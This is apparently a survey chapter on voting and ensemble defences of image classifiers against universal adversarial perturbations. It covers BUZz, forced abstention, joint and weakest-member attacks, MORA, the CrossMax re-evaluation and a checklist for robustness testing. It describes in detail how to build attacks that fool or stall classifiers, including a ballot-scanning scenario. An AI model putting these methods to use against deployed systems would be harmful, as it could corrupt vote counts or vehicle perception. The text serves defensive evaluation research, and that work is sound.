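If two members both misclassify an image, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the chance that they choose the same wrong class is 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong classes, and 11% on CIFAR-10, which has nine. An ensemble tested on CIFAR-10 will therefore tend to make more errors and abstain less than the same design on ImageNet.

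Universal perturbations concentrate errors in a few dominant labels. If two of the three members each send 60% of their errors to the same class, they agree at least 36% of the time when both are fooled. If their dominant classes differ and their remaining errors are scattered, they hardly ever agree. Almost every double failure then produces three different votes, so there is no majority and the ensemble abstains.

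An attacker would prefer to choose the class that the ensemble predicts. If a single targeted pattern works on two members with success rates $t_1$ and $t_2$, at least $t_1+t_2-1$ of all images would get a majority for the attacker's class. This lower bound is 40% when both rates are 70% and drops to zero when both are 50%. In the reference experiment, most targeted patterns reached rates between 50% and 70% on a single network.

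Members that are variants of one network are especially likely to fail together. Storing the network's weights at lower numerical precision is an easy way to produce such variants. But Devvrit and colleagues note that Tramèr and colleagues broke a majority vote among networks of different precision by attacking the sum of their logits. Requiring more votes before answering doesn't help much if the same perturbation moves every variant to the same wrong label.

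Because a universal attack adds the same pattern to every image, a successful one should cause a sudden rise either in one label or in missing labels. An operator who tracks both rates may notice the attack even though no single image looks suspicious.

### BUZz and the δ measure

Mahmood and colleagues call the region between two classes, where the ensemble abstains, a buffer zone. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker has to push the image across the whole buffer zone, which takes a larger perturbation than crossing a single boundary. If the members had identical boundaries, there would be no buffer zone. In their experiments, using different architectures did not make the members' boundaries different enough, so they also gave each member its own transformation of the image.

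Member $j$ multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix $A_j$, adds a fixed offset $b_j$ and resizes the result with an operation $r_j$. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the new widths range from 32 to 104. Each member trains on images transformed in its own way. When an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, member $j$ receives

$$r_j\big(A_j(x+\eta)+b_j\big) = r_j(A_jx+b_j) + r_j(A_j\eta)$$

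because resizing is linear. The same $\eta$ therefore reaches every member in a different form. This would also be true of a universal perturbation, although Mahmood and colleagues tested only per-input attacks.

The defence relies on keeping its transformations secret, because an attacker who knew them could easily compute gradients through them. Mahmood and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker sees only the labels the ensemble returns, but they allow the attacker the entire training set and unlimited queries. The attacker trains a copy of the defence on the returned labels and runs six standard attacks on the copy.

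To weigh security against lost accuracy, they propose a measure called δ. Let $p$ be the clean accuracy without the defence and $\gamma$ the drop in clean accuracy that the defence causes. Let $\alpha$ be the attack's success rate, counted only over images that the defence labels correctly before the attack. A missing label on an attacked image counts as a success for the defence, so the share of images that it handles properly under attack is $(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$. The measure is the distance between this share and the original clean accuracy:

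$$\delta = p - (p-\gamma)(1-\alpha) = \gamma + (p-\gamma)\,\alpha$$

For example, if $p = 92\%$, $\gamma = 15$ points and $\alpha = 10\%$, the defended ensemble labels 77% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeds on a tenth of those, or 7.7% of all images. So $\delta$ is 15 + 7.7 = 22.7 points, leaving 69.3% of images that the defence handles properly.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 93%. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

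| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success α (%) | δ (points) | Handled properly under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz, 2 members | 85 | 32 | 35 | 58 |
| BUZz, 4 members | 81 | 14 | 23 | 70 |
| BUZz, 8 members | 76 | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| One network, abstains below 0.95 confidence | 86 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| One network, abstains below 0.99 confidence | 79 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Two networks of different architecture | 86 | 37 | 39 | 54 |

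In their abstract, Mahmood and colleagues claim an attack success rate below 11% for a loss of 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy, but no single version achieved both the lowest success rate and the smallest loss. On CIFAR-10, the four-member version lost 12 points and 14% of attacks succeeded, while the eight-member version lost 17 points and 7% succeeded. On Fashion-MNIST, the four-member version lost 17 points and 11% of attacks succeeded.

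A single network with a confidence threshold of 0.99 did about as well on CIFAR-10 as an ensemble of four or eight. Much of the benefit on that dataset therefore seems to come from abstaining rather than from having several members. But the threshold gave only limited security on Fashion-MNIST, and Mahmood and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to make a single network err with high confidence.

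δ also treats missing labels inconsistently. On a clean image a missing label counts as a loss, but on an attacked image it counts as a success. In the worked example, all of the 69.3% could be missing labels, which would leave a robust accuracy of zero. Nor does δ distinguish wrong from missing labels among the 23% of images that the defence fails to label correctly even without an attack. Wrong labels under attack could therefore make up anywhere from 7.7% to 30.7% of all images. The measure also assumes that every image is under attack, so it can't show how common attacks must be before the loss of clean accuracy pays off.

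### Later tests of unanimous voting

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested BUZz alongside eight other defences. The attacker again trained a copy of each defence, this time with between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network, though it is unclear from that summary whether BUZz was one of the seven. Mahmood and van Dijk had helped develop BUZz, so the test wasn't independent.

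The group later renamed the defence Barrier Zones. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, including Mahmood, tested it in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), using classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. Their main Barrier Zones ensemble combined a vision transformer with a spiking network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. They chose this pair because attacks rarely transferred between the two. In physical tests with printed and scanned attack images, 4.6% of the images made to fool the spiking network also fooled the transformer, and 0.8% of those made to fool the transformer also fooled the spiking network.

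The ADBA attack, which needs only the classifier's labels, cut each member's digital accuracy to about 50% at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Eight Barrier Zones ensembles of two to six members all kept a reported accuracy of 100% against it. Acharya and colleagues still conclude that neither Barrier Zones nor adversarial training was completely robust across all their attacks.

The clean accuracy in this study shows why abstentions should be reported in their own column. Acharya and colleagues report 100% for the two-member ensemble on a validation set where the members scored 99.61% and 99.29% individually. A unanimous vote can't label more images correctly than its weaker member does, so disagreements probably didn't count as errors. If the members never made the same mistake, they would have disagreed on about 1.1% of the 10,652 images, or nearly 120 marks. The ensemble may well have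 made no wrong decisions, but someone would still have had to look at those marks. The perfect scores under attack may also include abstentions that weren't counted as errors.

### Forcing an ensemble to abstain

An attacker who can't make the ensemble output a wrong label may settle for making it abstain. Suppose the ensemble has $M$ members and outputs a label only when at least $\kappa$ of them agree. The attacker has to make $\kappa$ members predict the same wrong class to get a wrong label, but only has to fool $M-\kappa+1$ members, into any wrong classes, to prevent the correct one.

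| Members | Votes needed | Fooled members for a wrong label | Fooled members to prevent a right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to $M+1$, so for each extra vote required, the attacker must fool one more member to cause an error but one fewer to force abstention. Under unanimity, adding members gives the attacker more targets, because fooling any one of them is enough to force abstention.

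If the texture-and-shape ensemble answered only when IN, SIN and SIN+IN all agreed, it could label at most 7.5% of images correctly under the pattern computed on IN, because IN itself is right on only 7.5%. The attacker needs no knowledge of the other two networks. Hard majority voting was right on at least 17.25% of images under every pattern that Co and colleagues tried. Requiring unanimity might produce far fewer wrong labels than majority voting, but the system would be unable to answer for as long as the pattern stayed on the lens.

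The harm from forced abstention depends on what else the attacker can do. Someone who can put a sticker on a camera lens could also cover the lens, so forcing the ensemble to abstain gains them little. Forced abstention matters more when the attacker can alter selected images without anyone noticing, because the abstentions then look like those on ordinary difficult images.

### Why detection is not an easy way out

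Abstaining on attacked images is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it may seem, even though the ensemble only has to detect that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a classifier which robustly detects attacks up to a limit $\varepsilon$ can be used to build one that robustly classifies images attacked up to $\varepsilon/2$.

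Let $f$ be a classifier that may abstain. For a given clean image $x$ with true class $y$, suppose that $f$ labels $x$ correctly and that, for every change of size up to $\varepsilon$, it either outputs $y$ or abstains. A second classifier $g$ works as follows:

1. Take an image $x'$ that an attacker may have changed by up to $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that $f$ labels.
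3. Output that label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon$ away from $x$, so any label $f$ gives that image must be $y$. So $g$ is right for every attack up to $\varepsilon/2$.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to produce a practical classifier, but the construction is useful for checking claims. If the eight-member version of BUZz handled 71% of images properly under every possible attack at some limit, then a classifier with 71% robust accuracy at half that limit would exist. Since robust classification has proved so difficult, a surprisingly good detection result is a reason to suspect that the attacks used to test it were too weak. Mahmood and colleagues claim robustness only against black-box attacks on secret parameters.

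The proof doesn't carry over directly to an ensemble that resists only universal perturbations. The search may find a nearby image that differs from each input in a different way, so the total change from the clean image may vary between inputs, and a defence against one fixed pattern doesn't guarantee robustness to such changes. Detecting universal perturbations might therefore be easier than detecting per-input attacks, but this argument doesn't show whether it is.

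### Which uses can bear a missing label

Abstention suits tasks where someone can look at the image again and nobody gains from the delay. A laboratory that sorts microscope images can send unclear ones to a technician. A door that opens by face recognition can stay shut and require a key card, although an attacker could then lock people out. Abstention works much worse for an online platform that publishes an image whenever its classifier abstains, because the uploader of a banned image only has to make the members disagree.

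In ballot counting, the effect of abstaining depends on the rules for unreadable marks. Acharya and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a compromised printer to add a faint pattern to candidate A's empty bubble. If the voter then fills in candidate B's bubble, a fooled classifier detects two votes, and in the worst case the ballot is thrown out. If an ensemble instead abstains and passes the mark to an election worker, the attack only delays the count. But if officials treated a missing label as an invalid vote, an attacker could take votes away from B by forcing abstentions on ballots from areas that favour B.

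A vehicle has much less time. It can ignore a missing label in one video frame and rely on the frames before it, but a pattern on the lens affects every frame. A vehicle that uses an ensemble therefore needs a backup that works without the camera, or a safe way to stop.

The backup's capacity also limits how often the ensemble can abstain. Reviewers who can check 5% of all images can handle an ensemble that abstains on 3% of clean ones, but not an attack that raises the share to 90%. The builder has to decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. If the system then accepts the label of a single member, an attacker can flood the queue first and then needs to fool only that member.

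## Testing the ensemble against attacks made for it

Co and colleagues never tested their texture-and-shape ensemble on a pattern computed on all three members at once, and nobody else appears to have published that test. The worst-case accuracies they reported, 17.25% for hard voting and 20.37% for soft voting, are therefore only upper limits on the ensemble's true worst case. Joint attacks on other networks were much more effective than single-network patterns usually are, so both figures would probably fall under a joint attack.

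### One pattern computed on all the members

The missing test needs only a small change to the usual solver. The attacker raises the loss of the combined output $E$ instead of one network's loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(E(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Each step of a joint attack runs a batch of images through all three ResNet-50s, so it takes about three times as much compute as attacking one of them. The single-network patterns are also within the limit, so the most damaging pattern within it must do at least as much harm as the worst of them. If a joint attack leaves soft-voting accuracy above 20.37%, the optimiser has failed. Starting from the worst known pattern instead of from zero easily avoids this.

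In *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues ran a joint attack of this kind on three other ImageNet networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They used a limit of 10 out of 255, fitted each pattern on 50,000 training images and measured it on the 50,000 validation images.

Their first attempt averaged the three networks' logits with equal weights, and VGG-16 dominated the average. When they fed the pattern alone to the networks as an image, VGG-16's logits had a correlation of 1.00 with the averaged logits, against 0.76 for ResNet-50 and 0.69 for DenseNet-121. VGG-16's logits reached the hundreds while the other two networks' stayed at around 30 or below, so the optimiser could raise the joint loss by attacking VGG-16 alone.

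They combined two remedies. One lets the weights change during the attack, so that networks which are harder to fool get more weight. The other is a penalty that keeps each network's output distribution close to the combined one. The obvious penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, but it stops working partway through the attack. Let $t$ be the class that the attack is pushing towards, $p_f$ the combined probabilities and $p_k$ those of network $k$. Write $\hat p$ for the probabilities of all the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. Then

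$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f\,\|\,p_k) = \underbrace{p_f^t\log\frac{p_f^t}{p_k^t} + (1-p_f^t)\log\frac{1-p_f^t}{1-p_k^t}}_{\text{class } t \text{ against the rest}} \;+\; (1-p_f^t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_f\,\|\,\hat p_k)$$

As the attack succeeds, $p_f^t$ approaches 1 and the weight on the last term approaches zero. The other 999 classes then have almost no effect on the penalty, and VGG-16 dominates again. Weng and colleagues therefore used only $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_f\,\|\,\hat p_k)$, at full weight.

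| Labels changed by the joint pattern (%) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Most images on which two networks can keep their labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 95.8 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 29.6 |
| Adjusted weights only | 86.8 | 87.6 | 84.8 | 20.4 |
| Adjusted weights and penalty | 91.2 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 16.6 |

The last column shows the ceiling on hard-voting accuracy calculated from the results of Weng and colleagues, who didn't test a vote themselves. Balancing the attack nearly halves this ceiling, even though the balanced attack fools VGG-16 less often. A majority vote among these three networks could then be right on only about 17% of images, not counting the few that a network gets wrong without the pattern but right with it.

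The targeted results are worse for the defender. For eight randomly chosen classes, the balanced patterns sent an average of 58.5%, 63.2% and 60.6% of images to the chosen class on the three networks, which adds up to 1.82 votes per image. An image contributes at most three votes if the chosen class has a majority and at most one if it doesn't. So at least $(1.82-1)/2$, or 41%, of images would get a majority for the attacker's class. With equal weights, the same calculation gives 16%.

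These three networks have different architectures but all learned from the same ordinary photographs, so a texture-and-shape ensemble may be harder to fool all at once. But Weng and colleagues also tested their patterns on SIN, which wasn't one of the three networks they attacked. The jointly computed patterns fooled it more often than patterns computed on any single network did.

### Choosing a loss for soft voting

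An attacker can raise either the loss of the averaged probabilities or the average of the members' losses, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose three members assign the true class probabilities of 0.000001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average of their losses is 4.75, which looks like a successful attack, but the average probability is 0.53, so the ensemble is still right and its loss is only 0.63. An attacker who raises the average of the losses can waste most of the effort on a member that is already fooled.

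The loss of the averaged probabilities avoids that problem. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta\big(-\log \bar p(y)\big) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p_m(y)}{\sum_k p_k(y)}\,\nabla_\delta \log p_m(y)$$

The fraction gives most of the weight to members that still assign the true class a high probability, which the attack has not yet fooled. However, the gradient of $\log p_m(y)$ shrinks in proportion to $1-p_m(y)$ as a member becomes certain. Other things being equal, the gradient from a member at 0.9999 is 1/5,000 the size of the gradient from a member at 0.5. A very confident member can therefore add almost nothing to the total gradient on clean images, where the attack begins.

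Computing the attack on averaged logits, or at a higher temperature, restores a useful gradient. The evaluator then tests the resulting pattern on the real soft-voting ensemble.

Lowering the true class's probability may also not be enough, because soft voting can still be right when each member prefers a different wrong class. The evaluator should therefore also try a loss that rewards one shared wrong class:

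$$\max_{c\ne y}\ \bar p(c) - \bar p(y)$$

This margin is positive exactly when soft voting is wrong. It is also bounded, so the optimiser gains little by making an already misclassified image worse.

### Attacking a count of votes

A count of votes has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to decide which members to push. According to Devvrit and colleagues, the only method in the literature in 2020 was to attack the sum of the members' logits and hope that the vote would change too. They added three others:

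- The weakest-member attack looks at the members that are still right, finds the one with the lowest probability for the true class, and takes a small step against it. It repeats this until the majority is wrong or the steps run out.
- The summed-objective attack adds up the members' attack losses instead of their logits.
- The majority-subset attack ignores some members and attacks just enough of them to break the majority. With three members there are three pairs to try.

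Each can use any standard optimiser for its steps. One option is AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks. Devvrit and colleagues took the two most useful attacks from it. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two hard-voting ensembles. One has three TRADES members, and the other has a PGD, a MART and a TRADES member.

| Attack | Three TRADES members (%) | PGD, MART and TRADES (%) |
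|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on summed logits | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| RayS, which sees only the output label | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| C&W on every pair | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| FAB on the weakest member | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| B&B on the weakest member | 56.9 | 58.7 |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | **54.9** | **57.3** |

Moving AutoAttack from the summed logits to the weakest member lowers the mixed ensemble's score by about eight points, but lowers the score of the three TRADES members by only four. The summed-logit attack therefore exaggerates the benefit of diversity: the mixed ensemble leads by 6.4 points under that attack but by only 2.4 under the stronger one. In earlier tests, with FAB on the summed logits, the mixed ensemble even scored 77%.

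Single networks are much less sensitive to the choice of attack than voting ensembles are. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) tested the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences with one strong attack and with a combination of 17, and the results differed by less than a point. So a standard attack is a fairly reliable test of a well-trained single model, but not of a voting ensemble.

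Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS, which doesn't use gradients, to check for gradient masking. It did less damage than the weakest-member attacks. This is some evidence against masking, but it's not conclusive, because attacks that see only labels are usually weaker anyway. Their pair attack could also have been stronger, because they reported accuracy for the one pair that did the most damage over the whole test set, whereas an attacker who sees each image can choose the most damaging pair for that image.

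To turn the weakest-member attack into a universal one, the evaluator can work through batches of images:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch, and save each member's label and its probability for the true class.
2. Leave out the images on which the majority is already wrong.
3. For each remaining image, pick the correct member with the lowest probability for the true class.
4. Take one step that raises the loss of the chosen members on their images, and cut the pattern back to the limit.

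The weakest member can differ from image to image, so a single step may attack all three members. Each new pass has to recheck the left-out images, because later steps can undo earlier successes. Devvrit and colleagues tested only per-input attacks, so it is unknown how well this version works.

The pair attack looks especially promising against the texture-and-shape ensemble. If an attacker optimised against only IN and SIN+IN and reduced each to 8% accuracy, hard voting could reach at most 16%, however accurate SIN remained. That is below the published worst case.

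Trying every subset takes a lot of compute when the ensemble has many members. Nine members have 126 subsets of five, so the weakest-member attack is more practical. If the ensemble can abstain, the evaluator should also run a second set of attacks that push members towards the same wrong class, because untargeted attacks may only cause abstentions.

### When the members' gradients cancel

In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) examined ensembles trained to give their members different weaknesses. The best known are ADP, which makes the members spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes; GAL, which penalises gradients that point the same way; and DVERGE, which trains each member on attacks computed against another.

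This kind of training can cause the attack to fail while leaving the ensemble vulnerable. If two members' gradients point in nearly opposite directions, their sum is small, and a step along it hardly affects either member. Yu and colleagues attacked an ensemble that summed the logits of eight members, and the attack often succeeded even though most members still gave the right label.

MORA (model-reweighing attack) changes the members' weights at every step. It measures how easy it is to attack the ensemble through a given member by how much the combined output changes when that member's output changes slightly. In soft voting with two classes, this slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the member's probability for the true class. The slope is about 25 times as large for an undecided member at 0.5 as for a member at 0.99. It is also very small for a member that is certain of the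 wrong class.

Yu and colleagues tested soft voting, hard voting and logit summing. For hard voting, they replaced each vote with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which approximates a vote but has a gradient. Most of the ensembles had zero or nearly zero robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.02 (about 5 out of 255) on CIFAR-10, and at half that limit on CIFAR-100.

Earlier papers had already reported signs of weakness in ADP. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that an eight-member ADP ensemble has 4.9% accuracy under a direct attack but only 0.4% under a transfer attack. A direct attacker knows more and should lower accuracy at least as much, so this result suggests gradient masking. *TRS* (2021) mentions that ADP fails once an attack runs for enough steps to converge. *Two is Better than One* (2025) still builds a compact ensemble defence on the ADP, GAL and DVERGE training losses.

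The MORA results are compatible with those of Devvrit and colleagues, who used ensemble members that were all adversarially trained and fairly robust individually. Together, the two papers suggest that voting can add a few points when the members are already robust, but that training members to differ doesn't replace making each one robust. The 57.3% figure dates from 2020, before MORA, and nobody seems to have checked whether MORA would lower it.

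### Combined defences that failed

The idea that several weak defences might combine into a strong one predates these ensembles. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested it on three designs against an attacker who knew each defence in full.

One of them, feature squeezing, runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the output probabilities differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling attacked images from clean ones, but only against attackers who ignored the defence. He and colleagues measured how large a change they needed, as the Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images with pixels on a scale of 0 to 1:

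| Average change needed to fool the classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothed image | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |

Smoothing didn't help. Reducing the colour levels forced the attacker to make larger changes, but they were still small, and the attack succeeded on every image. The combined detector wasn't much stronger than colour reduction alone.

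The next design, an ensemble of one generalist classifier and others that each specialise in some of the classes, also failed. The last design combined three attack detectors that different groups had developed independently, but fooling all three took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one. He et al. found that the same attacked images often worked against several defences. A voting ensemble has this problem when its members share weak points.

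Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were ensembles. One was ADP, and another was the majority vote among networks of different numerical precision. The third gave each class a binary code, had the members predict the bits, and chose the class with the nearest code, so that a few wrong bits wouldn't change the label. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and that an evaluator has to adapt the attack to each defence by hand. Standard attack suites and MORA are therefore only starting points.

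Other defences have a similar record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and describes the field as a cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. It reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, although the method reduces clean accuracy and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack.

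### CrossMax and its re-evaluation

One ensemble defence appeared to be an exception to this pattern. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a single ResNet-152 several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. They attached a small classifier to each of several inner layers and treated these classifiers as an ensemble. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. These results were close to or above the best published ones, without any adversarial training.

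They combined the members with a new rule, CrossMax, because a single fooled member can dominate an average of logits. The rule works as follows:

1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its top class scores 0 and the rest are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class the median of its scores, or the $k$-th highest, and output the class with the best result.

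The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an extreme bid has limited influence.

With the median and an odd number of members, CrossMax can differ from hard voting only when no class has a majority, barring exact ties. If most members rank a class first, most of that class's scores are zero after step 1 and stay zero after step 2. Its median is then zero, the highest possible value, so the class wins.

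This also shows why it is hard to attack with gradients. As long as the true class has a majority, its score stays at zero, however close the members voting for it are to switching class. With three members, a wrong class's score is its second-highest rating after step 1 minus its highest. An optimiser can raise that score by making two members give the class equally low ratings, which doesn't bring the ensemble closer to an error.

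In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the version with inner layers. They trained it with the released code, which uses the third-highest score for this version, and first repeated the AutoAttack test. On CIFAR-10, they measured 61.8% accuracy under attack instead of the original 72%, which they attribute to the smaller models and shorter training in the released code. They then strengthened the attack step by step.

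| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | **10.9** | **13.6** |

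The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. The resulting images fooled the real defence more often than images made by attacking it directly, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The random noise also hid the gradients, and averaging over many runs largely removed that effect. These results come from only 100 test images, so the final figures could be off by several points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance.

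There were two other warning signs beforehand. A plot of the loss around an image showed a very spiky surface, on which an optimiser easily gets stuck. The original attack also failed a test with planted weaknesses. In this test, the evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack found it in only 60% of cases.

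The first version of the re-evaluation had its own error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured the perturbation limit from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could be up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Some claims about CrossMax remain untested. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported even higher accuracy, about 78% and 51%, after adding light adversarial training, but they hadn't released those models. They also applied CrossMax to ten separately trained ResNet-18s, which is closer to an ordinary voting ensemble. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 6/255, they found 17 times the robust accuracy of standard averaging. That comparison used gradient attacks from AutoAttack, so much of the gain may come from masking, as with the main result.

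### A checklist for the evaluator

A fair comparison of voting rules also needs transfer attacks of similar quality, and these vary widely. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterative attack computed on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 7.5% of images, while a newer attack called GRA, with the same source network and limit, fooled it on 46.3%. An evaluator who used the basic attack against one rule and GRA against the other would mostly be measuring the difference between the attacks.

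For an ensemble that has to resist universal perturbations, a sound test includes at least the following:

- Held-out images. Fit the patterns on one set of images, choose the most damaging pattern on another, and report accuracy on a third.
- Several starts. Begin from zero, from random patterns and from each member's own pattern, and report how much the results vary as well as the worst one.
- A sweep of ε. Accuracy should fall steadily as the limit grows. At 255 out of 255, a pattern of extreme values turns every image into the same picture, so no classifier can label more than 0.1% of the ImageNet validation set correctly. An attack that gets nowhere near this is broken.
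- More steps. Keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
- Transfer from a smooth substitute. Compute patterns on averaged logits and at several temperatures, then score them on the real voting rule. If they do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack suffers from gradient masking.
- Attacks on parts of the ensemble. Include the weakest-member attack, every majority subset if there are few enough, and weights that change during the attack, as in MORA.
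- Equal effort for both voting rules. Allow the same number of gradient computations for each, so that three pair attacks on hard voting are matched by three starts against soft voting. Then score both rules on all the patterns, whichever rule they were meant for.
- A planted weakness. Check that the attack finds a universal pattern which the evaluator has deliberately trained the members to be fooled by.
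- A separate scoring script. Save each finished pattern to disk, and let a second program check its size against the limit and measure the accuracy of the unmodified ensemble.

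## Clean accuracy: what is lost and how to keep it

Voting among similarly accurate classifiers lowers clean accuracy little, if at all, and sometimes raises it. The larger losses come from abstaining when members disagree, and from members that lost accuracy when they were trained for robustness. Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often the operator's system is attacked.

### Where the losses come from

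In the texture-and-shape ensemble, soft voting had 0.11 points lower clean accuracy than IN, the best member, and hard voting had 2.89 points lower. The weak member is SIN, which labels only 60.18% of clean images correctly. Under hard voting, SIN affects whether the ensemble is right only when exactly one of IN and SIN+IN is right. If both are right, SIN's vote changes nothing, and if both are wrong, a correct vote from SIN can't make the ensemble right.

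The published accuracies show how well SIN did there. Let $b$ be the share of images that IN and SIN+IN both get right, $d$ the share of contested images, and $s$ the fraction of those that SIN gets right. Hard voting is right on $b + sd$, which was 73.24%. The average accuracy of IN and SIN+IN is $b + d/2$, which was 75.36%. Subtracting one from the other gives, with $d$ in percentage points,

$$s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2.12}{d}$$

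So SIN was right on fewer than half of the contested images. For example, if 15% of images were contested, it got about 36% of them right. This assumes that abstentions counted as errors, as the results suggest. Contested images are harder than average, so a member that is right 60% of the time overall can easily fall below half on them.

Shared difficulty also explains why voting among three networks was no more accurate than using one. If the networks erred independently, the majority would be right on 79.1% of clean images. Overlapping errors helped hard voting under attack but hurt it on clean images, where most members are right and would outvote a single mistaken member.

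Averaging reduces the harm from a weak member if that member is less confident when it is wrong. Co and colleagues didn't publish SIN's confidence, but *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) measured the confidence of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap between the model's top two probabilities averaged 0.85 on clean images it labelled correctly and 0.43 on those it got wrong. In a soft vote, a typical mistake by such a member therefore has about half the influence of a typical correct answer.

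Members much weaker than SIN can combine well. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained four networks together on CIFAR-10. Individually, the networks had clean accuracies of 63.8%, 79.1%, 69.1% and 49.0%, but averaging their probabilities gave 87.6%. A majority vote could have been right on at most 87.0% of images, because the members cast 2.61 correct votes per image on average and a majority of four needs three. However, these networks had learned to complement one another, because the training loss depended only on their average. Networks trained separately, such as IN and SIN, have not learned to do this.

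Abstention causes a different kind of loss. BUZz, which requires a unanimous vote, lost between 8 and 17 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A majority vote loses less, and falling back on the soft-voting label can recover part of that loss. The remaining losses are then the images that two members assign to the same wrong class.

The third cause is robust training. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A leading adversarially trained network had 75.22% clean accuracy, while an ordinary one had 91.38%. If every member has lost a similar amount of clean accuracy, no voting rule is likely to recover all of it.

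### How often attacks must occur for the loss to pay off

Suppose that a share $q$ of all inputs carry the perturbation. A classifier's overall accuracy is then $(1-q)$ times its clean accuracy plus $q$ times its accuracy under attack. Let $L$ be the clean accuracy that an ensemble loses against a single network, and $G$ the accuracy it gains under attack. The ensemble is ahead when $qG > (1-q)L$, which means when $q$ is above the break-even rate

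$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

| Comparison | Clean loss L (points) | Gain under attack G (points) | Break-even rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voting against IN | 0.11 | 12.87 | 0.85 |
| Hard voting against IN | 2.89 | 9.75 | 23 |
| Hard voting against SIN+IN | 1.35 | 8.92 | 13 |

Soft voting did better than SIN+IN on both clean and attacked images, so there is no break-even rate between them. Soft voting does better overall than IN if more than about one input in 118 is attacked, while hard voting does so only if the share is above nearly one in four. For a sticker on a lens, $q$ is the share of operating time that the sticker is in place.

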